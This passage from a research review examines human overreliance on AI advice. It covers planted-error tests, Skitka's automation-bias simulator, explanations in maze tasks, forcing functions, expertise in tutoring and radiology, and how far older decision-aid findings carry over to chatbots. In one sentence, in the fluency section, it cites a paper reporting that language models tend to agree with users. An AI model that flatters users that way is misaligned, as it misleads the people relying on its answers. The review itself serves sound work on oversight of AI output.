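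The second difficulty is that people's miss and false-alarm rates change with the share of errors. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed experiments in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When only 10% were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells, even though the experimenters had told them the share. The miss rate fell and the false-alarm rate rose as cancerous cells became more common. At the 10% share, taking the majority verdict of seven students didn't help and seemed to make misses slightly more common, because most students tended to make the same mistake. A second reviewer may therefore add little if both reviewers expect the work to be fine.

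Practice can shift these expectations too. Epping and colleagues also ran an experiment on a platform where people label medical images and get feedback on some of them. Cancerous cells always made up 20% of the images without feedback. People who saw 50% cancerous cells among the feedback images missed fewer cancerous cells than those who saw 20%. The experiment used cell images rather than text, but a similar shift would complicate any test of practice with many planted errors. Staff tested the next day might catch more errors, and reject more right answers, only because they still expect many errors. This is another reason to wait several weeks before testing and to count both missed errors and rejected right answers.

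One way around the problem is to keep the test realistic and plant a single error after a long run of correct answers. Each person then provides only one result, which is whether they accept the error. Detecting a fall in the acceptance rate from 60% to 48% would take about 270 people in each group. A separate block with more errors could follow, to measure how well people tell right answers from wrong ones.

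A large employer could plant the errors in daily work instead. If 500 staff each handle 50 replies a week and one reply in 500 contains a planted error, they will see about 50 of these errors a week, or about one per person every ten weeks. The software would have to stop those replies before they reached a customer. Staff should know that these tests happen, but not when.

### When no single answer is right

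Refund replies are right or wrong, but essays and reports mostly aren't, so evaluators have looked for other signs of reliance.

One measure is how closely the finished text resembles the AI's. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) asked 47 people to write about a short story, with and without an AI suggestion. One of their four measures divides the number of different words that two texts share by the number of different words in the two combined. People who had seen the suggestion scored 0.108 on average, compared with 0.093 for those who hadn't. The second figure is needed as a baseline because any two texts about the same story will share some words. The gap was wider when the AI had supplied a full answer (0.128 against 0.104) and negligible when it had supplied only bullet points.

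The gaps are small, and Welzel and Vincent call their tests exploratory. Their similarity scores also don't show whether people copied errors, because all of the suggestions were accurate. If an assistant writes "refund within ninety days" when the rule is thirty, someone who corrects it to "refund within thirty days" scores 0.6 for similarity, while someone who writes "customers have three months" repeats the mistake and scores zero.

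Another approach is to record what people do on screen. Liu and colleagues, who planted errors in a chatbot's answers, also logged every click, scroll, copy and paste, and used software to group similar stretches of activity. In the trip-planning task, the people who adopted the most errors typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who adopted the fewest copied and pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text afterwards. In the summarising task, some of the more careful participants read through the task page before consulting the chatbot.

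Logs capture behaviour that people may not remember or admit. But the logged patterns differed from task to task, and participants had to use the chatbot, under time limits that made it hard to finish the tasks without it. Logs also don't show whether someone checked a paragraph before pasting it. If staff learn that their employer counts pastes, they can retype the text instead.

Questionnaires can at least distinguish kinds of reliance on AI. Hossain and Nawmi developed a 20-item scale and tested it on 382 undergraduates at an American university. The scale distinguishes strategic reliance (deliberate use with critical evaluation), instrumental reliance (handing over small jobs such as grammar), dialogic reliance (working ideas out in conversation) and dependent reliance (handing over most of the writing). Answers to the items for each type are acceptably consistent, and the scale works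 similarly for men and women and for students of different subjects.

The evidence for the scale comes from a survey and 14 interviews, so it doesn't show whether students who describe themselves as critical catch more errors. A companion study, *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers*, classified only 4.5% of students as dependent. That figure may be accurate, or few students may want to describe themselves that way.

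The companion study also shows a fault in other questionnaires. Strategic users scored lowest on the usual questions about results, because those questions are about what students achieve by using AI. A course that taught people to use AI more selectively could therefore look like a failure.

For most courses, counting planted errors remains the better measure, even when the work is open-ended. Liu and colleagues put 11 false statements into the chatbot's summary of an article and 20 into its travel advice, then measured what share remained in each person's finished work. This measure can't distinguish writers who noticed an error from those who dropped the topic, and it misses weak arguments copied whole from the chatbot. Evaluators of a writing course could also have teachers grade the arguments without knowing which students took the course.

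## Which findings about older decision aids still hold

Most trials of training people to check the output of language models have been too small to detect a modest benefit, so a course designer could borrow from research on older decision aids. That research spans decades and covers cockpit monitors, software that diagnoses faults in a plant, and classifiers that label one case at a time. It includes findings on instruction, practice with errors, explanations, forced reflection and expertise. Whether a finding applies to a chatbot depends on what caused it in the laboratory, which is often a small detail of the experiment.

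### Telling people to verify

*Automation*, Linda Skitka's report to NASA, describes experiments on automation bias in which students did a simplified version of a pilot's job on a desktop computer. They steered with a joystick and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed a point on the map or a gauge entered its red zone. An automated monitor told them when to press and which button. The experimenters told the students that the monitor sometimes failed, but that the gauges and the map, on the same screen, were always right.

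In an experiment with 80 students, half had a monitor that announced events and gave directives, and half did not. Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.4 of the six events it failed to announce, while the others missed 0.2 of the same six. Those with the monitor also followed 3.9 of its six wrong directives, even though they underestimated its accuracy, guessing on average that 82% of its directives were right when the true figure was 94%. The monitor was still worth having, because students with it responded correctly to 89 of the 100 events and students without it to 84.

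Skitka then tried to reduce these errors with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Everyone had the monitor, but the instructions differed.

| What the students learned in training | Wrong directives followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| They could check the monitor against the gauges and map | 3.84 (64%) |
| They must check it | 3.31 (55%) |
| They must check it, and people tend to overrely on such aids in two specific ways | 2.59 (43%) |

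The students could err by missing an event that the aid didn't flag or by following a directive that conflicted with the gauges. Half of them saw the word "Verify" beside every directive. Neither that prompt nor a second crew member made a detectable difference. Nothing Skitka tried reduced the number of missed events.

The briefing cut the share of wrong directives that students followed by 21 percentage points. The published means and spreads imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 34 points, so the effect was probably real. It is less certain that the briefing worked better than simply telling students to check. By the same rough calculation, the difference between those two groups could easily be due to chance, although Skitka's own test found a difference. Even the best-briefed students still followed 43% of the wrong directives, so *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*,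 a later review, is right that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" if "prevented" means eliminated.

The nearest modern equivalent of the "Verify" prompt is the disclaimer beside a chatbot's answer. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested one with 400 people. Each person answered two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two photographed jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that might be good or bad, and answered again. The disclaimer improved appropriate reliance on the logic questions but not on the jars. This may be because people can check an argument against the text of the question but can't count the beans hidden inside a jar.

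Longer instructions have done no better. The text given to the Estonian pupils told them to verify, but it didn't detectably reduce overreliance. So the older finding that telling people to check changes little mostly holds for chatbots. The exception was a task where people had what they needed to check the output.

None of the trials described so far tested Skitka's more successful briefing with language models. Their texts and videos mostly described the machine's faults, while Skitka's briefing told students about their own likely mistakes. A chatbot course could easily include this warning, but it would probably help less than it did in the simulator, because Skitka's students could check a directive by glancing at a gauge.

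### Meeting the aid's failures in training

Trainers can let people see an aid fail instead of warning them that it might. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) compared the two approaches with engineering students who supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, software raised an alarm, named the fault and suggested a repair. Students could check the diagnosis by clicking to see tank levels, gas flows and a graph of recent readings.

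All the students heard that the software could fail. For half of them, it also failed during training, raising no alarm for two of the ten faults, and the experimenter gave feedback on what they had detected. In the 100-minute test, the software raised no alarm for two of the 14 faults and gave a wrong diagnosis for the final fault.

The first time the software failed to flag a fault, 80% of the students who had only heard a warning missed it, compared with 18% of those who had met failures in training. Practice also made students check the system more often when no alarm was showing (19 clicks a minute, compared with 14). By the second unflagged fault, the gap in missed faults had almost gone (22% and 18%). One real failure seems to have taught the warned students about as much as practice taught the others.

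Of the students, 74% followed the wrong diagnosis, split almost evenly between the groups. This isn't strong evidence that practice fails to protect people from wrong advice, because with 23 students and one wrong diagnosis each, the experiment could reliably have detected only a difference of about 50 percentage points. The practice also included no wrong diagnoses. In an earlier experiment by Bahner and colleagues, it did, and the students checked diagnoses more thoroughly but looked no harder for problems when the software reported none. They appear to have learned that the diagnoses could be wrong, but not that the software as a whole needed watching.

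Checking more did not always prevent errors. About a fifth of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, three or four people, had opened every reading they needed to refute it. A trainer who only tracks whether people open the policy manual would miss this kind of mistake.

Practice on errors has had similar results with language models so far. Clerc's pupils asked more follow-up questions after their workshop. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected more wrong answers when they had a bonus and immediate marking, but still followed more than half of the wrong answers they consulted. The old finding therefore broadly holds, in that people check more after meeting errors but still accept a good deal of wrong advice.

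No one has tested whether people who check a chatbot's output learn only about the kind of error they have met. If they do, staff who practise on invented references won't look any harder for a missing caveat. But a chatbot's errors may be harder to tell apart than a faulty alarm and a faulty diagnosis, because the user sees one stream of text. A lesson about one kind of error might then carry over to the others, or make users distrust everything the chatbot writes. An experiment could train one group on invented facts and another on omissions, then test both groups on both. Until someone runs it, it is safer for training to include every kind of error that would cause serious problems at work.

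### Explanations and the cost of a check

In most experiments with older aids, people given an explanation accepted wrong advice at least as often as they did without one, although designers had hoped explanations would help people see when the aid was wrong. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that checking most of those explanations was as hard as doing the task. For example, someone who has to guess the calories in a photographed meal gains little from a list of guessed calories for each ingredient.

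Five studies with 731 people tested the idea using mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's route highlighted in the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

In small mazes, the highlighted route made no difference to overreliance because people could solve these mazes easily. In medium-sized mazes, it had no clear effect. In the largest, 50 squares by 50, people with the highlighted route accepted clearly fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the named exit. The same route written out in words ("left, up, right") was harder to follow and did no better than no explanation.

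The later studies made checking easier and increased the reward for it. In one, 15 people saw the line turn blue where it crossed a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong answer. In another, people overrelied less when a correct maze earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In the last study, people valued explanations more when they were easy to follow and when the maze was harder. These results fit the rule that a check is worthwhile when p × d × L exceeds c, since the highlighted line lowers c and the bonus raises L.

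*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally, based on earlier experiments, that an explanation helps with a decision only as far as it lets a person verify the answer, whether or not it faithfully describes how the AI reached that answer. Highlighting the words that led a classifier to call a review fake shows what influenced the classifier, but not whether the review is fake. A person can check an answer to a factual question against a passage from a trusted source that contains the answer.

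Fok and Weld sorted 29 comparisons from published experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. It did in five, and in all five people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. In 21 others it did not, and people working with the AI did no better than the better of the two alone. The remaining three were ambiguous, because people did just as well with the AI's answer and a confidence score. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the comparisons themselves and could see the studies' results. Some of the calls also look close. For example, written arguments about long documents were classified both ways, apparently because in one case people could question the AI.

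Two experiments with language models had similar results. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people hard questions with definite answers, along with replies from a fictitious model called Theta. The replies included supporting detail, links to sources, both or neither. Supporting detail made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Links made them rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones, though the increase was smaller than with detail. In signal detection terms, detail shifted people's criterion for accepting an answer, and links improved their discrimination between right and wrong answers.

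Kim and colleagues also found that people followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself. The researchers had not planted the contradictions, which appeared in only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers. Those three questions may therefore have been unusual in some other way.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 members of the public to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. GPT-4 gave a verdict on each case and was right in 16 of every 20. In some rounds people saw only the verdict, and in others they also saw GPT-4's written reasoning, or the praise with the important words highlighted. The acceptance rates for right verdicts and the d' values in the table are calculated from the published accuracy figures, treating each group as one person.

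| | Followed wrong verdicts | Followed right verdicts | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors, verdict only | 66% | 79% | 0.41 |
| Tutors, verdict and written reasoning | 75% | 85% | 0.34 |
| Public, verdict only | 76% | 87% | 0.42 |
| Public, verdict and written reasoning | 80% | 88% | 0.36 |

Written reasoning made people follow more wrong verdicts (p = 0.004), and highlighting had no significant effect. People took 10 to 12 seconds a case with the reasoning on screen, instead of six or seven, which suggests they read it. But it gave them another claim to accept and nothing to check it against, because whether praise is effective is a matter of judgement.

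The finding about explanations therefore holds well for language models, but their mistakes can be harder to find than those in the mazes. When the simulated AI was wrong, its route always went through a wall, so anyone who traced the line would find the mistake. A language model can argue coherently for a wrong answer, and checking every step may reveal nothing. Trainees will usually learn more by asking for something they can open or run, such as a passage, a link or a test, than by asking the model for its reasons.

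### Making people think before they accept

When people won't check output on their own, an interface can make them do so with a cognitive forcing function, a step they must complete before they can accept the output. The best-known experiment on these functions, by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), used a simulated aid that judged food from photographs. Vasconcelos and colleagues give the example of making people wait before an explanation appears. They report that people accepted fewer wrong suggestions but also fewer right ones, and did best with the versions they liked and trusted least.

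Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) describe the same experiment as one that asked people why a suggestion might be wrong. In their own study, they tested forcing functions on 214 people doing writing tasks with a generative AI that produced a plan and then a draft. Before judging whether the draft was ready, one group answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, another considered how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and the rest did neither.

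The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, and they didn't increase the mental effort people reported. Doing both exercises was no better and may have been worse. Participants thought the "what if" exercise was more helpful, so a designer who relied on users' opinions would have picked the weaker of the two.

Ghosh and colleagues set out to measure overreliance, changes of mind, mental effort and perceived helpfulness. Their research questions did not cover the rejection of good drafts, which was the drawback in the older experiment. Their result improves on the old finding about effort, but it doesn't show whether people became better judges or only stricter ones.

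The experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson gives more reason to worry about this. Everyone had to answer alone before seeing GPT-4o's advice, which is itself a forcing function, so the experiment measured the effect of adding further steps. Highlighting the words the model was least certain about had the least effect on reliance and left people with a worse impression of the advice. Giving the advice without the answer, so that people had to work it out, made them better at sticking to their own judgement when it was right, but they needed much more time.

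All three additions, including the disclaimer, tended to make people rely less on good advice as well as bad. Bo and colleagues also found that people's confidence rose more after wrong choices about whether to rely on the advice than after right ones, which gives them little reason to go back and check.

Forcing people to think still reduces overreliance, and it still makes them miss some right answers, at least on reasoning and estimation tasks. A short question about assumptions seems to take little effort, while reconstructing an answer takes a lot.

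A course can teach people to make a habit of asking what a reply assumes. For the refund assistant, a trainee might ask whether a reply assumes that the customer bought the item at full price. Xiong's trial of a fading checklist in Chongqing may help show whether people keep asking once no interface requires it.

### How far expertise protects people

Employers often count on experienced staff to catch what novices miss, but the review of automation research quoted earlier found automation bias in experts as well as in naive users. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment in which the accuracy of 27 radiologists fell sharply when the AI's suggestion was wrong, even though they had the images in front of them and the training to interpret them.

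The review ranks such evidence below that of the large screening trials because it comes from single studies or simulated readings. AI support helped in the trials. Swedish screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. An expert can therefore do better with an aid over thousands of cases and still be easily misled on the few where it errs, as Skitka's students were.

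Experts may also lose skill by using the aid. In one study of colonoscopy, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before AI became routine and in 22.4% afterwards. A comparison of two periods can't rule out other causes, such as a change in the patients. But if AI use did cause the decline, an organisation that relies on its experts to catch errors should have them still do some of the work unaided.

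In the tutoring experiment, tutors followed 66% of GPT-4's wrong verdicts when they saw only the verdict, and the public followed 76%, a significant difference. Without any AI, tutors got 52% of the same cases wrong and the public got 54% wrong, so the wrong verdicts added about 14 percentage points to the tutors' error rate and 22 to the public's.

The tutors were more sceptical of GPT-4's verdicts, both wrong and right, but they were no better at choosing when to override it. The two groups' d' values are almost identical (0.41 and 0.42). Since GPT-4 was usually right, the tutors scored slightly lower overall, at 70% compared with 74%. Either group would have scored 80% by accepting every verdict. The tutors were also young, with an average age of 22, so the result is weak evidence about people with decades of practice.

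The tutors' advantage on wrong verdicts shrank from about ten points to five when GPT-4 also gave its reasons. The drop could be chance, or a fluent argument may persuade people with some knowledge to set aside their doubts. An experiment with more experienced staff could test the second explanation.

Expertise therefore seems to protect people only partly, whether the aid is a classifier or a language model. The planted errors in the trial of AI-trained doctors also suggest this. How experts use their knowledge matters for a course. Experts who know where they have information the model lacks, as the doctors in Pakistan sometimes did, can concentrate there, but those who simply trust AI less than other people do will behave like the tutors.

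### Fluency, open-endedness and verification cost

These three properties are said to make language models harder to oversee than older aids. Each claim is plausible, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

The finding that the effort of checking affects overreliance has the best support. Vasconcelos and colleagues kept the maze and the AI's answer the same and changed only how easy the route was to follow, and overreliance changed with it. This isolates the effort of checking cleanly, but in a puzzle that isn't part of people's work. The evidence with language models is harder to interpret. The links that Kim and colleagues added made checking easier, but links also look like a sign of quality. The search results in the study by Nahar and colleagues changed the effort of checking but also supplied new information. Easier checking doesn't always improve decisions. People who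 checked an agent's work with a new interface found errors faster but were no more accurate.

**Fluency.** *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) also argues that people mistake fluency for reliability, and adds that models imitate experts and tend to agree with the user. It draws on other research and doesn't include an experiment on fluency.

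The older experiments show that fluency isn't necessary for overreliance. Skitka's monitor displayed short commands, and students followed 64% of the wrong ones. The spacecraft software displayed a fault and a repair, and 74% of students accepted a wrong diagnosis. The closest thing to a test of fluency is the tutoring experiment, which compared two displays. Prose raised acceptance of wrong verdicts and highlighting did not, although people spent about as long on the page with each. But the prose also contained arguments that the highlighting lacked, which could explain the difference.

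A proper test would give two groups the same right and wrong answers at the same length, in polished prose for one group and clumsy prose for the other. If people accepted more wrong answers in the polished version but no more right ones, fluency would be doing harm. Until such a test is done, the warning "it sounds confident, so be careful" has the same weakness as the Estonian pupils' warning, because it applies to almost everything a current model writes.

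**Open-endedness.** *Augmentation or erosion?* contrasts bounded tasks, such as spotting a tumour in an image, with open-ended diagnosis. AI help improved performance on the bounded tasks in randomised trials but didn't improve American doctors' diagnostic scores. Open-endedness may not explain the difference, because the doctors in Pakistan gained a great deal from GPT-4o on the same kind of diagnosis. The contrast also concerns how much AI helps, not how often people accept its errors.

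Open-ended output may make overreliance worse, because omissions are hard to see and, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, an answer can be partly correct. But it may also reduce overreliance, because a writer who reworks a draft has to read it and may drop some of its errors, unlike someone who just clicks "accept". An experiment could present the same false claim as one option in a list and as a sentence in a page of advice, then count how often each version ends up in people's final answers.

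Real-world data offer no quick answer to whether findings about older decision aids still hold for generative AI. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models label 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, by whether overreliance played a part. Reports involving overreliance have become more numerous as AI has spread, and they have made up a sustained share of all incidents over the past decade. This gives no obvious sign that chatbots changed the pattern. But the database includes only incidents that somebody noticed and reported, so it would miss a wrong figure that nobody caught in a briefing.

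### Should a designer trust the older research?

The case for trusting the older research is that people haven't changed. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that users weigh the effort of checking against the consequences of a mistake, and that calculation doesn't depend on whether the advice comes from a cockpit monitor or a chatbot. Research on these different machines also tends to reach similar results. Explanations make people more likely to accept both right and wrong advice in either setting, warnings tend to reduce overreliance but increase underreliance, and trained people are misled too.

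These findings may not carry over to generative AI, because checking was easier in the older studies. Skitka's students could compare the monitor's message with an always-accurate gauge a few centimetres away. Bahner's students could call up every reading they needed with a mouse click. In the maze task, anyone could see that a wrong route crossed a wall. Someone who asks a chatbot to summarise a market has no such easy way to check the answer. The sources may be behind a paywall, disagree with one another, or not exist, and finding out takes longer than reading the summary.

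The older aids also had fixed jobs. A student could learn that a program's diagnoses were reliable but its alarms were not, and this stayed true throughout the session. A chatbot answers questions about anything, and its developer may change it next month. It also responds to what the user says, which made the chatbot in Jones and colleagues' experiment more persuasive, whereas the older aids could only make statements. Participants in the older studies first used their aid in the laboratory, while most chatbot users have already had hundreds of conversations, nearly all of which seemed to go well.

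These objections cast more doubt on the size of the effect than on its direction. A briefing on overreliance probably wouldn't make chatbot users worse at checking, but it might help them by, say, five points rather than the 21 it helped Skitka's students. The older figures are best treated as estimates of what training can achieve when checking takes almost no effort.

Some uses of language models give people a reliable way to check the output, much as a gauge did for students in the older research. Staff using a refund assistant can check it against an open policy manual, and programmers can run tests written before the code. Training designers can apply the older findings to such tasks with some confidence. For a market summary or a legal memo, they first have to provide something to check against, such as a folder of approved sources or a colleague who knows the field. Otherwise trainees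 will be expected to make checks that aren't practical for them.

Repeating Skitka's comparison with staff would be an inexpensive way to find out how much of the training's effect carries over. One group would be told that they can check the refund assistant, another that they must, and a third would also be told about the two mistakes that people tend to make. If the briefing worked as well as in the simulator, about 35 people in each group would be enough to detect the effect, provided that scores varied as much as Skitka's did. If it worked half as well, the company would need about 135 in each. Skitka's report includes no figures on how the training affected students' use of correct directives, so the new study should also count the correct replies each group rejected.
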